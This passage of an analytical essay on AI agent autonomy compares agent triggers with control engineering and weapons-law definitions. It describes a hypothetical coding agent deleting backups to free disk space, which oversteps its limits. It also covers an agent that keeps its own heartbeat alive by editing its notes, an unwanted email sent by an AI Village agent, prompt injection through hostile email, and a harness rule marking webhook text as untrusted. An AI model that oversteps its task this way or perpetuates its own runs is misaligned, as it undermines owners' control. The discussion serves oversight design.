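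Agents can get into similar runaway loops. If two mail agents answer each other's messages and each incoming message starts a run, every reply triggers another, and only the time the models take to write slows the exchange. If both agents instead check their mail every fifteen minutes and answer a given conversation once per run, neither can send the other more than four replies an hour in that conversation.

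Some products already limit how often runs can start. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code, its coding agent, save tasks that run without them, but it rejects schedules that would start a task more than once an hour. It also caps the number of events per hour that can start a task from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, and drops any events above the cap. A cap stops a runaway loop, but it may also drop an important event.

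### What starts current agents

Two products besides Claude Code show the range of triggers in use in 2026. OpenClaw is software for running a personal AI agent, and Hermes is an agent from the company Nous Research.

| What starts the run | Type in control engineering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person's request | Event-triggered, with the person supplying the event | A programmer clicks "Run now" on a saved Claude Code task |
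| A schedule or "heartbeat" | Time-triggered | OpenClaw's routine check, every 30 minutes by default |
| A message or webhook | Event-triggered | A proposed code change on GitHub starts a Claude Code review |
| Another agent's call | Event-triggered | An OpenClaw agent launches a sub-agent |
| A time the agent chose | Self-triggered | Follow-ups that OpenClaw once inferred from conversations |

A webhook is a message that one program sends to another automatically when something happens. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool calls Claude Code when the number of errors in a company's software crosses a threshold, and the agent investigates and drafts a repair. This matches the engineers' description of event-triggered control almost exactly.

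A heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent to check whether anything needs attention, usually without a specific job. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the Hermes harness waits until the conversation is idle, then inserts the owner's saved instruction as an ordinary user message. Someone reading only the transcript could easily think a person had just typed it. Anthropic distinguishes more clearly between a saved instruction and live approval. When a trigger fires in Claude Code, the saved prompt counts as the agent's assignment, but it "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". For example, an owner who wrote "tidy up the repository" in March has not approved a deletion the agent proposes in June.

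An assessor learns little from knowing only that another agent's call started a run. Kopetz (2002), in *Time-Triggered Real-Time Computing*, counts a chain of tasks as event-triggered if each one starts when the previous one finishes, but the assessor needs to know what started the chain. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a manager agent that starts on its trigger, hands out work to helpers and comes back only with the decisions that a person must make, so every helper's run starts with a call from the manager. The assessor should follow the calls back to a person, a clock, an outside event or a model that picked the time. This identifies only what set the timing, because whatever starts a run need not have set its goal.

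Self-triggered runs are the rarest of the five kinds in these products. OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks* describes an earlier version that could start background work from "inferred commitments", which were follow-ups the software picked out from conversations and raised later. Version 2026.8.1 removed the feature, and OpenClaw's *Automation* now tells users who want a reminder to create a job and give it a schedule and instructions.

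An agent may still trigger some of its own runs indirectly, through its notes. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the 30-minute check reads a private set of notes that the agent can rewrite during a run, and the harness skips the check if someone has explicitly left the notes empty. An agent that always leaves itself one more item would therefore keep its own checks going. The owner still sets the interval, but the agent can influence whether the next run happens and what it works on.

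Records of what starts each run can be incomplete. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Automation* states that scheduled jobs always created a task record and heartbeats never did, so an assessor who relied on those records would have missed every heartbeat. Start times can also mislead. Anthropic warns that tasks set for exactly nine o'clock can begin several minutes late, which makes scheduled runs look irregular. An agent that starts whenever the nightly backup finishes will look much like it runs on a schedule, even though the backup triggers it.

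### An agent that polls acts on events

The mail agent is time-triggered by the definition above, but on most runs it finds no new mail and stops. It acts only when someone has written to it, so to the sender it behaves like an event-triggered agent with a delay. If messages arrive evenly through the day, they wait seven and a half minutes on average and at most fifteen, plus the time the run takes.

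Engineers call this polling and have long known about the equivalence. Åström and Bernhardsson observed in 1999 that most event-based controllers were by then digital systems that measured very fast and did nothing until the condition was true. They found that this works nearly as well as a true event trigger if the checks are much more frequent than the events. Kopetz includes polling in his definition of a time-triggered system, in which every task periodically checks its surroundings for work to do.

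OpenClaw's guide describes two ways to monitor an inbox. A scheduled job can check it every 30 minutes, or a plugin can start the agent when a new email arrives. A rule that was strict for event-triggered agents and lenient for scheduled ones would fail the repackaging test, because a company could switch from a trigger to a schedule in an afternoon, and customers would notice only that replies came a little later.

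A polling system can still miss an event that starts and ends between two checks, such as an alarm that sounds for five minutes and resets itself. Polling also limits how often the agent can act, which matters for the two agents that answer each other.

The polling version, though, was less cautious in how it handled email. In that earlier OpenClaw design, the heartbeat read the inbox with the full context of the owner's main conversation, while the email plugin accepts only certain senders and opens each message in an isolated session. An attacker who sent a hostile email would therefore have had more to exploit in the polling version. These differences come from choices by OpenClaw's developers, not from the type of trigger, but they can matter more than the type does.

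### Predictable or unattended?

Safety engineers have long preferred systems triggered by a clock to systems triggered by events. Kopetz, who worked on computers for cars and aircraft, gives the example of electronic brakes with a separate computer at each wheel. The computers send each other messages at set times. If one fails, the other three detect the failure as soon as its message is overdue, and they redistribute the braking force so that the car still stops safely. In an event-triggered design, silence could mean either that a computer has failed or that nothing has happened, and the others would have to exchange extra messages to find out which.

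Triggering a system by a clock also leaves far fewer situations to test. In *The Time-Triggered Paradigm*, Elmenreich, Bauer and Kopetz (2003) write that the environment determines an event-triggered system's timing unpredictably. Designers have to guess how many events will arrive and in what combinations, and if they guess wrong, their predictions about meeting deadlines can't be relied on. Elmenreich and colleagues do see a use for event triggers in sporadic work and on devices that must save power. *Time Triggered vs. Event Triggered* adds that a clock has limited benefits where the environment keeps changing.

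People who oversee AI agents tend to treat a clock as a mark of autonomy, while the brake engineer would count it as a safety feature. NHIMG's *Autonomous Agent Trigger*, an entry in a glossary on the security of software identities, defines such a trigger as an event that starts an agent without a human making the request in real time. It lists schedules alongside webhooks and sensor readings, so the mail agent's clock qualifies. The worry is reasonable, because if a run reaches a decision at three in the morning that its owner ought to make, it must either wait or go ahead alone.

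Engineers and overseers have partly different concerns. Engineers want to know when a system will act, and overseers want somebody to be there when it does. A nightly backup runs at a predictable time with nobody there, and hardly anyone minds, because everybody knows what it will do.

The engineering argument stops applying to agents at that last condition. Kopetz assumes that, before the system runs, its designers know the longest time each task can take, and that the starting times don't depend on the data. *From time-triggered to time-deterministic real-time systems* goes further and requires code that follows the same sequence of steps for every input. A language-model agent is nearly the opposite. The mail agent's next run may last two seconds or an hour, and what it does depends on what strangers have written. Its clock makes only the start of the run predictable. The harness can restore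 a maximum duration by stopping a run after a set time, but this doesn't limit what the agent does before then.

A person's request has a similar weakness, because the programmer who starts a coding agent may have left by the time it does anything important.

### Two sharper questions

Neither "is there a clock?" nor "is there a person?" sorts systems by what people are actually afraid of. A rule would do better to put two other questions about the trigger:

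- Can a person foresee when the system will act, and on what?
- Does fixed code judge whether the condition for acting is true, or does the model?

For both, the condition must include everything required before the system acts on the outside world. For the mail agent, this means that the clock has ticked, a new message has arrived, and the model has classified a reply as allowed under the owner's standing instructions. Counting only the tick would reintroduce the problem with polling.

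| System | Can a person foresee when? | Can a person foresee on what? | What judges the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Roughly | Yes, the heater | Fixed mechanism |
| Landmine | No | No | Fixed mechanism |
| Driverless taxi | Yes, when a passenger books | The route, but not who will be on the road | The passenger |
| Coding agent | Yes, when a programmer asks | Yes, the chosen folder | The programmer |
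| Mail agent | Only the times it checks | No, anyone may write | The model |

The thermostat and the landmine are both triggered by events and both have a fixed condition, but the resident knows what the thermostat will switch on, while the soldier who laid the mine cannot know who will step on it or in which year. Rules on weapons emphasize that difference. The landmine also shows why the second question is not enough on its own, since a fixed condition can still be a terrible one.

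Narrowing what can trigger an agent makes its runs easier to foresee. If the mail agent's owner restricts it to messages from six colleagues, the owner still can't predict when they will write, but does know whom the agent will answer. Foreseeing what an agent will act on is usually more useful than foreseeing when it will act. Some systems, such as fire alarms, are useful because nobody can foresee when they will go off.

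The second question matters because an assessor can check fixed code. Claude Code's GitHub trigger has filters that compare a proposed change's title, labels or branch with values the owner has chosen. One of Anthropic's examples starts the agent only when somebody has attached the label "needs-backport". Two assessors who read that filter will agree on what it does. OpenClaw's example of a scheduled check instead tells the model to report only changes that "need attention". Nobody can list in advance which changes a model will report under that instruction. It may classify the same change differently in another run, and the author of an email can try to influence the result.

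Fixed code can also behave unexpectedly. In one filter mode of Claude Code, a pattern has to match the whole title, so an owner who enters "hotfix" to catch urgent repairs will miss "hotfix for login page". But a tester can discover this in a minute by trying a few titles, and the filter will treat those titles the same way next week.

In many systems, a fixed filter decides which messages reach the model, and the model decides whether to respond. Such a system should count as model-judged, with the filter counting in its favor under the first question. The filter also needs to be hard to fool. NHIMG's main concern is that companies check an agent's credentials but not the source of the event that starts it, so a forged message can set off a run with genuine permissions. Anthropic plans for this in Claude Code, which has a web address that outside programs can use to start a task. Anyone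 with the secret token can start the task and attach text, but the harness labels the text as untrusted and adds an instruction not to follow any instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to.

An owner can also attach several triggers to one task. Anthropic describes a code review that runs every night, after each release and on every new proposal. The nightly runs are easy to foresee, but an assessor who saw only that trigger would miss the other two. The assessor should classify the system by the trigger that is hardest to foresee, and should review the classification whenever the owner adds a trigger, which takes a few clicks.

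## How weapons rules define autonomy by what triggers a strike

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. The most precise definition in that debate comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, and is based on what triggers each strike.

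### The ICRC definition, clause by clause

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It then explains what "without human intervention" means:

- A person activates the weapon.
- Sensors supply information from the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals.
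- The weapon compares this information with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature and speed of one type of military vehicle.
- A match triggers the force, and nobody chooses the particular target.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area looking for radars, has all four features. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) says a crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where any target is. The Harpy compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives at the radar if they match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

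A landmine has all four features too. A soldier arms it, the fuze measures weight, and the target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. The definition requires neither AI nor a feedback loop, and the ICRC calls mines that their victims set off "rudimentary autonomous weapons". A mine that a soldier detonates with a switch is not autonomous, even if it contains the same explosive. A time bomb also falls outside the definition, because it responds to a clock rather than to anything it senses. Polling lets a company turn an event trigger into a schedule, but a mine that checked its fuze once a second would still meet the definition, because it would explode in response to what the fuze had measured.

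The ICRC's definition covers mines, even those with simple pressure fuzes, and some circling munitions, such as the Harpy. It also covers close-in weapon systems, which are automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and similar systems on armoured vehicles. It excludes autonomy in other functions, so it doesn't cover a drone that only navigates by itself, however advanced, or a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support software, which helps people choose targets.

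### Why the trigger matters to the ICRC

The user of such a weapon does not choose the specific person or object that will trigger a strike, and probably won't know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Yet the laws of war require attackers to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The answers can change quickly. A civilian vehicle is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it has returned to civilian use. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also be hard for a sensor to distinguish from one about to fire.

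The ICRC concludes that users must make these judgements when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out throughout the area and period of its operation. That is realistic only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

In the Lieber Institute's article, the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that activation is the wrong moment, mainly because the duty to verify a target applies to the specific object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that a sensor has detected a launcher rather than a civilian vehicle, and nobody can check that before the weapon has found something. Sari also argues that the ICRC cannot cleanly separate the technical tasks it lets machines perform from the legal judgements it reserves for people, because matching a sensor reading to a profile is part of both. Finally, the ICRC itself says attackers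 must keep gathering information during an attack, so if the attack begins at activation, the machine must do some of that gathering.

The first objection is hard to answer in general, but the ICRC's limits weaken it. If only warships match the profile and no merchant ships are nearby, little remains to verify after launch. Both sides still classify a weapon as autonomous if its specific target has not been chosen when it is activated, but they disagree about who must check the target afterwards.

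### The Pentagon's version

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is an older rule with a similar test. The version of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition doesn't mention sensors or profiles, so whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends almost entirely on what "select" means.

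The directive has a separate class for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This class includes homing missiles that find their target after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a particular tank and autonomous when a crew sends it to look for any tank.

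Under the directive, a weapon that can fire without human approval counts as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can stop it, as a sailor might with a ship's defensive gun. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

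The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input. Scharre (2023), who annotated the text for the think tank CNAS, reads this as barring autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The directive excludes mines, although a mine that lasts for decades would break that rule.

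### The UN expert group's version

The Group of Governmental Experts under the weapons convention has repeatedly changed how it describes the weapons its draft covers. The July 2024 version covered a weapon that "after activation, can select and engage a target without further intervention" (reprinted in the campaign group Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text*, 2024). The group dropped the verb "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari complains that delegates debated the verbs for two years without settling what selecting a target consists of.

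The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the resulting text, which covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without its human operator intervening. The text quoted no longer mentions activation, and it doesn't mention sensors.

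According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded two understandings before the adoption. The first was that a weapon's capability determines whether the characterization covers it, whatever its designers intended. A weapon falls outside the characterization when people select a "specific group of targets", and the second understanding was that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined that group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to strike, the characterization covers the weapon.

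The table applies the three texts to the same weapons.

| Weapon | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | UN group, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine set off by a footstep | Autonomous | Outside its scope | Arguable |
| Mine set off by a soldier's switch | Not autonomous | Outside its scope | Not autonomous |
| Ship's defensive gun that fires unless a sailor stops it | Autonomous | Autonomous, supervised | Autonomous, if it is capable of killing |
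| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, if it is capable of killing |
| Missile locked on to a tank its crew chose | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Software that only recommends targets | Not autonomous | Not a weapon by itself | Not autonomous |

The UN text may or may not cover a mine set off by a footstep, because it is unclear whether a pressure fuze "identifies" anything. The three texts agree on most of the other cases, which is encouraging for a trigger test. They disagree on the mine partly because states already have separate treaties on mines.

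### How states limit these weapons

Most armed forces already use autonomous weapons within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, they generally aim these weapons only at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. In its 2023 report, summarized in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN group called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

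Mines are the large exception, though states tried limits before they agreed to a ban. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless when their user lost control of them. Rules from 1996 added fences, monitoring and limits on how long a landmine could stay active. Most states decided that these rules were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban landmines designed to be set off by a person, but not those designed to be set off by a vehicle. This ban is the clearest example of a trigger test in force, because whether a state that joined the treaty may use a landmine depends on what can set it off.

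The ICRC wants to extend this approach. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It also asked the group to restore a limit from earlier drafts that would have confined autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks but not requisitioned buses. The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and would limit the number of strikes a weapon can carry out.

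States have not turned any of this into a new treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it thought the text understated delegates' progress. A review conference in November had to decide by consensus whether to negotiate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on the last night, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

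The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The September wording is only a working characterization, so any other rule that copies it would be using draft language.

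### How the trigger test scores

The trigger test is easy to verify for simple weapons, because anyone with a mine's design can tell what sets it off. It is harder to verify for a drone that needs human approval only because of a software setting, since the owner can change the setting after an inspection. The UN group's reliance on capability helps, because a weapon with an unattended mode counts as autonomous even if nobody has switched that mode on. An update can still add such a mode later, and the ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again whenever a modification changes how it functions.

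Two assessors would readily agree about the two kinds of mine but might disagree about an officer who sees three tanks in a field and orders a weapon to hit any tank there within the next minute. The officer has arguably picked a specific group, but has described it as a class. The distinction matters less in practice as the area and time shrink, so a rule could set a maximum for both instead of trying to settle every such case.

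Companies could try to avoid the rules by selling a weapon's parts separately, with one supplying the sensor, another the software that picks the target and a third the launcher. Earlier UN drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", and the final phrase, "operating together", makes this kind of avoidance harder. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the phrase may now cover too much. In a military network, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that strikes it can change from one engagement to the next, so nobody can always say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Equipment that could merely feed information to a strike might count as part of an autonomous weapon. This is a real drawback, but a regulator can add exemptions to a broad definition more easily than it can bring in a system that the definition missed.

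The trigger test is weakest as a measure of danger. It puts a closely watched gun that shoots down missiles in the same class as a forgotten mine, so rules need separate limits on targets, time and area to tell them apart. It also leaves out software that recommends targets to people. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that the UN group's draft characterization would not cover such systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An officer who approves each recommendation after a few seconds has still formally selected the target.

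The ICRC definition covers the right systems mainly because it is limited to weapons. Without that limit, it would cover nearly every automatic device in a house. A thermostat, for example, meets every other part of the definition. A resident switches it on, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the heater turns on when the temperature matches the profile, which is anything below 20 °C.

### What carries over to software agents

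The most useful idea for software is the distinction between activating a weapon and triggering each strike. A programmer who starts a coding agent has only activated it. If the programmer asks it to delete four named files, the programmer has selected the targets, like the crew whose missile locks on to a chosen tank. If the programmer asks it to delete whatever looks unused, the programmer has supplied a target profile, and the agent finds the files that match. Both runs start the same way, but in the second the programmer doesn't know which files the agent will delete.

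The mail agent's standing instructions are also a profile, because they describe kinds of message and not particular senders. The military limits have counterparts for the agent, such as a list of permitted recipients, an expiry date and a maximum number of replies. An owner who can stop the agent but doesn't approve its replies supervises it as the sailor supervises the defensive gun, and the agent is still autonomous.

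Under a weapons rule, an assessor knows to examine the strike, but an AI agent can take thousands of different actions, most of them harmless. A rule for agents would first have to name the actions that matter, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers. Even then, it could miss harm that builds up slowly. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds did its damage through a series of ordinary transactions, none of which resembled a strike.

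Profiles also differ in whether people can inspect them. Engineers and operators assemble the Harpy's library before launch, and an inspector could read it. A profile like "looks unused" has no such list, so only the model judges what matches. By the ICRC's standard, a weapon that chose its targets this way would probably be too unpredictable to use. That standard would be too strict for an agent whose mistakes people can usually undo, but it is reasonable for actions they can't. An agent that can edit its own instructions raises a further problem, because it may end up acting on a profile that no person wrote.

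## Trace who set the goal

Many buildings with hot-water radiators have two controllers, and one determines the other's setpoint. The outer controller measures the room temperature and calculates how hot the water should be, for example 40 °C plus 5 degrees for every degree the room is too cold. If the resident wants 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the water's setpoint is 55 °C. The inner controller measures the water temperature and adjusts a valve until the water reaches 55 °C. Once the room has warmed to 19 °C, the outer controller lowers the water's setpoint to 45 °C.

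Engineers call this arrangement cascade control. They use it because the inner loop can correct a problem in the boiler before the room has time to cool. It also means that the answer to "who set the goal?" depends on which layer the assessor examines. The resident chose 20 °C, but nobody chose 55 or 45, because the outer controller calculated them. If a landlord's program sets the room to 20 °C by day and 16 °C at night, the resident didn't choose the room temperature either.

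### Subgoals three layers deep

An agent that splits a request into subgoals works like a cascade. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to make a shop's checkout page load in under two seconds.

| Layer | Goal | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Load the checkout page in under two seconds | The programmer |
| First subgoal | Speed up the slowest database query | The model |
| Second subgoal | Build an index, a lookup table that makes the query faster | The model |
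| Third subgoal | Free 20 gigabytes of disk space for the index | The model |

Suppose a person asks an agent to make a web page faster, and the agent deletes last month's backups to free space. Each subgoal serves the goal above it, and the page does get faster. An assessor who looks at the request concludes that a person set the goal, while one who looks at the deletion concludes that a model did. Both are right, so a rule that refers only to "the goal" fails the agreement test. Assessors should trace the goal directly behind each consequential action, as well as the original request.

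Anyone who knows the outer controller's formula can calculate every setpoint it could produce for the radiators. If the room stays between 10 and 20 °C, the water's setpoint stays between 40 and 90 °C. By choosing the room's temperature, the resident has in effect accepted that whole range. The programmer cannot do the same with the coding agent, because nobody can list in advance the subgoals that a language model might write for a slow page.

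### What a system may change while it runs

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, classify systems by what they can change about their own control during operation. They consider four things:

- the controller's parameters, such as its gain
- the choice of controller
- the workflow, meaning how parts such as estimation, planning and control are connected
- the goal

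Each of these may be fixed, selected from prepared options or generated while the system runs. Choices designers made before deployment, such as which tools to include, do not count. The result is a scale of five levels, each including the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system can do while running | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a fixed policy | A thermostat |
| 2 | Adapt its parameters and keep a memory | A controller that adjusts its own gain |
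| 3 | Choose among prepared tools and strategies | A controller that calls a planning tool when it predicts a large error |
| 4 | Rearrange its workflow | A controller that inserts a new estimator and planner between its sensors and its actions |
| 5 | Change its goals and design | An agent that replaces the objective it is working towards |

Eslami and Yu use "autonomy" more narrowly than most people do. They call a system autonomous if it produces its own control actions without outside intervention, under a fixed arrangement. It has agency if it can change that arrangement. A thermostat and a landmine are therefore both fully autonomous but have no agency. Worley's proposed restriction on closed loops lacked this distinction.

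An agent's level on the scale still depends on which layer of goals is counted. Eslami and Yu use the goal variable for reference values that the system generates as it runs, which would include subgoals. On that reading, the coding agent reaches level 5 when it decides to free disk space. If only the programmer's request counts as the goal, it reaches only level 4. A rule that borrowed the scale would need to specify whether subgoals count.

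### Stable separately, unstable together

Eslami and Yu's main mathematical result is that changes which are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. They start with a system that recovers from disturbances at a rate γ when nothing else about it changes. Adapting, waiting for information and switching controllers each use up some of that margin. For the system in their simulations, the remaining margin is

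λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T.

Here ρ is the speed of adaptation, τ is the total delay and T is the average time between switches. The constant ν is the largest factor by which a switch can increase the measure of the system's deviation, and L and β convert adaptation and delay into the same units as γ. If λ is above zero, the system is certain to settle. The full version has further terms for rearranging the workflow and revising the goal, so every kind of change a level 5 system makes reduces the same margin.

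The simulations used γ = 0.609, L = 0.8, β = 2.5 and ν = 2.2. The first two rows of the table are Eslami and Yu's own cases. The third applies their formula to moderate values: an adaptation speed of 0.3, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a switch every four seconds.

| Case | Adaptation | Delay | Switching | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that settled | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.197 | +0.217 |
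| Simulation that diverged | 2.800 | 0.500 | 1.971 | −4.662 |
| Moderate values | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.197 | −0.078 |

The moderate case illustrates the result better than the diverging simulation, where adaptation alone uses more than four times the available margin. In the moderate case, any one or two of the three terms fit within the margin of 0.609, but all three together exceed it. The condition guarantees stability when it holds, but the system might still settle even though the condition fails here.

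Another of their simulations gives more direct evidence by switching between two controllers that were each stable on their own. Without delay, the system settled only if the switches were at least about 1.3 seconds apart, and the necessary gap grew as the delay increased. A coding agent that drops its plan after every test result, before the last change has had time to show an effect, risks similar instability. Eslami and Yu propose requiring a clear margin before any switch, which guarantees a minimum time between switches.

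Nobody can yet put numbers into this formula for a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for such systems, and they leave out errors in interpreting language. Their result still gives rule-writers a reason to limit combinations of powers, since a company that tests memory, tool choice and replanning separately has not tested how they work together in the agent it will sell. A stable agent can still be unsafe, because it can reliably pursue a goal that nobody wanted.

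### Goals and solutions

Lawyers divide the layers more simply. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use two terms from a 2025 paper by Miehling and colleagues: goal autonomy, which they say only the human user has, and solution autonomy, which the user grants to the AI. Under this division, the programmer has goal autonomy over the two-second target, and the three subgoals belong to the agent's solution.

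The distinction helps explain why an agent can be unpredictable even when a human sets its goal. Legal responsibility for a machine or a human agent usually depends on which risks people could foresee and what they did about them. Reed and colleagues argue that solution autonomy weakens this basis, because an agent that chooses its own means can act in ways its user never expected. It may recruit untrustworthy helpers, for example, or put the user's aims ahead of a customer's interests. But the distinction can only be applied once somebody has decided where the goal ends and the solution begins. For example, "free some disk space" is a solution for the programmer but a goal for the helper agent instructed to do it.

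*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of control on the idea that goals are layered. Being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever sets a goal is an "entity", and whatever achieves it is a "system". A thermostat is only a system, but a delivery driver is both an entity who decides how to drive and part of the system through which the delivery company meets its own goals. An AI can also be an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

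For Chin and colleagues, being in control also requires the ability to reset goals. A job seeker whose applications keep failing can send more, or can drop the goal and retire early. Someone who can no longer change a goal they chose years ago has lost some control, even though the goal is still theirs. This suggests that an assessor could also ask who can withdraw the goal now.

### The case for mandates

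Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that whether an agent is autonomous depends on whether anyone holds a mandate over it, not on where its goals came from. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a person's behalf, which that person created and can revoke. Ferreira calls an agent with a mandate "delegated" and any other agent autonomous, even if a person wrote every goal it has, because handing over a goal without keeping any authority ends the delegation. On this view, a driverless car is not autonomous if its owner enters the destination and can override the trip.

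Goal origin and revocability are separate properties, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Someone can revoke it | Nobody can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| A person set the goal | Thermostat | Landmine that nobody can find |
| A model set the goal | Coding agent's subgoal of freeing disk space | The imagined 2028 system that chose its own goals and took over the economy |

The landmine strongly supports Ferreira's account. A soldier set its goal, so it passes a test of human origin, but it is dangerous largely because nobody can call it off. A thermostat's setpoint is a minimal mandate in this account, since the resident gives the device its task and can change or clear it at will. The mandate also does better on the evidence test, because an assessor can try to revoke an instruction today and watch what happens, whereas the origin of a goal may lie in a model's training.

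The coding agent is a harder case. The programmer could have revoked the request at any moment, so the agent was delegated throughout, yet the backups were still lost. Revocation protects people only if they use it in time. Ferreira does not claim that a mandate makes an agent safe, and uses a separate term, "agency loss", for delegated agents that depart from their mandate. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical. The mandate test is a good way to find systems that nobody can stop, but evaluators still need to examine what systems that can be stopped are doing.

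### When a standing mandate becomes action

Timing is a particular problem when a mandate has no end date. Ferreira points out that most current agents need something to start them, and that research has concentrated on what they do once started. Ferreira calls the earlier decision about when to do something, and whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent, the activation problem.

The paper's example is a personal agent that notices three things at once: a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours. The work warning should probably come first, but if the family messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should. No fixed ranking of the three sources works in both situations, so the agent has to judge which to put first.

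Ferreira models this judgment by giving each of the agent's commitments a level of readiness. The agent considers acting only when that level exceeds a threshold. The threshold generally rises when the action is riskier, the agent is less certain or interrupting someone would be more disruptive. It falls when the matter is urgent or when doing nothing could cause harm. Ferreira notes that an attacker can lower the threshold by sending a message that fakes urgency.

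Under Ferreira's definition, a command must come from someone with authority over the agent, tell the agent to do something, and call for action now. A standing mandate doesn't meet the last condition. It authorizes actions without ordering any particular one, so the agent must decide when the mandate applies, as the mail agent does with each new message. The owner can revoke the mandate at any time but doesn't know when the next reply will go out, or therefore how long there is left to object.

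### An instruction that excludes nothing

Both tests have trouble with very broad instructions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 paper about agents that set their own tasks, observes that such an agent's goals are always constrained by its construction or its system prompt (the standing text that a developer gives the model), even if that prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

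Suppose an agent with that prompt decides to email a thousand artists. It passes a test of goal origin because its goal traces back to a person. It also counts as delegated, and so passes the mandate test, because its owner can revoke the prompt. The agent would pass both tests whatever it did, including starting a magazine or buying advertising, so neither test can be used to assess the emails.

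Ferreira's partial answer is that a proper mandate records a scope, a duration and a tolerance for risk, and that the agent should prefer, among the actions that satisfy it, the one that changes and consumes least. This would have helped with the checkout page, which only needed to load in two seconds, but it does not help when the goal is to "maximize" creative impact, because no amount is ever enough.

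This has already happened on a small scale. In AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, AI agents with their own computers and a group chat pursue open-ended goals for hours a day. In an incident investigated by the programmer Simon Willison, one agent emailed a stranger as an "act of kindness" to thank him for his contributions to computing, and the recipient was furious. Staff could have stopped the agent at any time, but they could not retract the email after it was sent.

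An assessor can detect this problem by trying to name a plausible subgoal that the instruction rules out. For example, "Make the checkout page load in under two seconds, and change only the page's own code" rules out deleting backups, while "Maximize your long-term creative impact" rules out almost nothing. When an instruction rules out nothing relevant, the assessor should record the model as the origin of the subgoal, even though a person wrote the instruction.

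### What agents do without a task

Researchers have run agents without giving them a task, and the results support treating the model as the origin of the agents' goals. If the goals change when researchers swap the model but keep the same prompt, the difference must come from the model.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran such an experiment with six models from four companies. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agents could only save notes and send messages to a human operator. The harness called each agent again as soon as it finished, for ten cycles, and Szeider ran each model three times.

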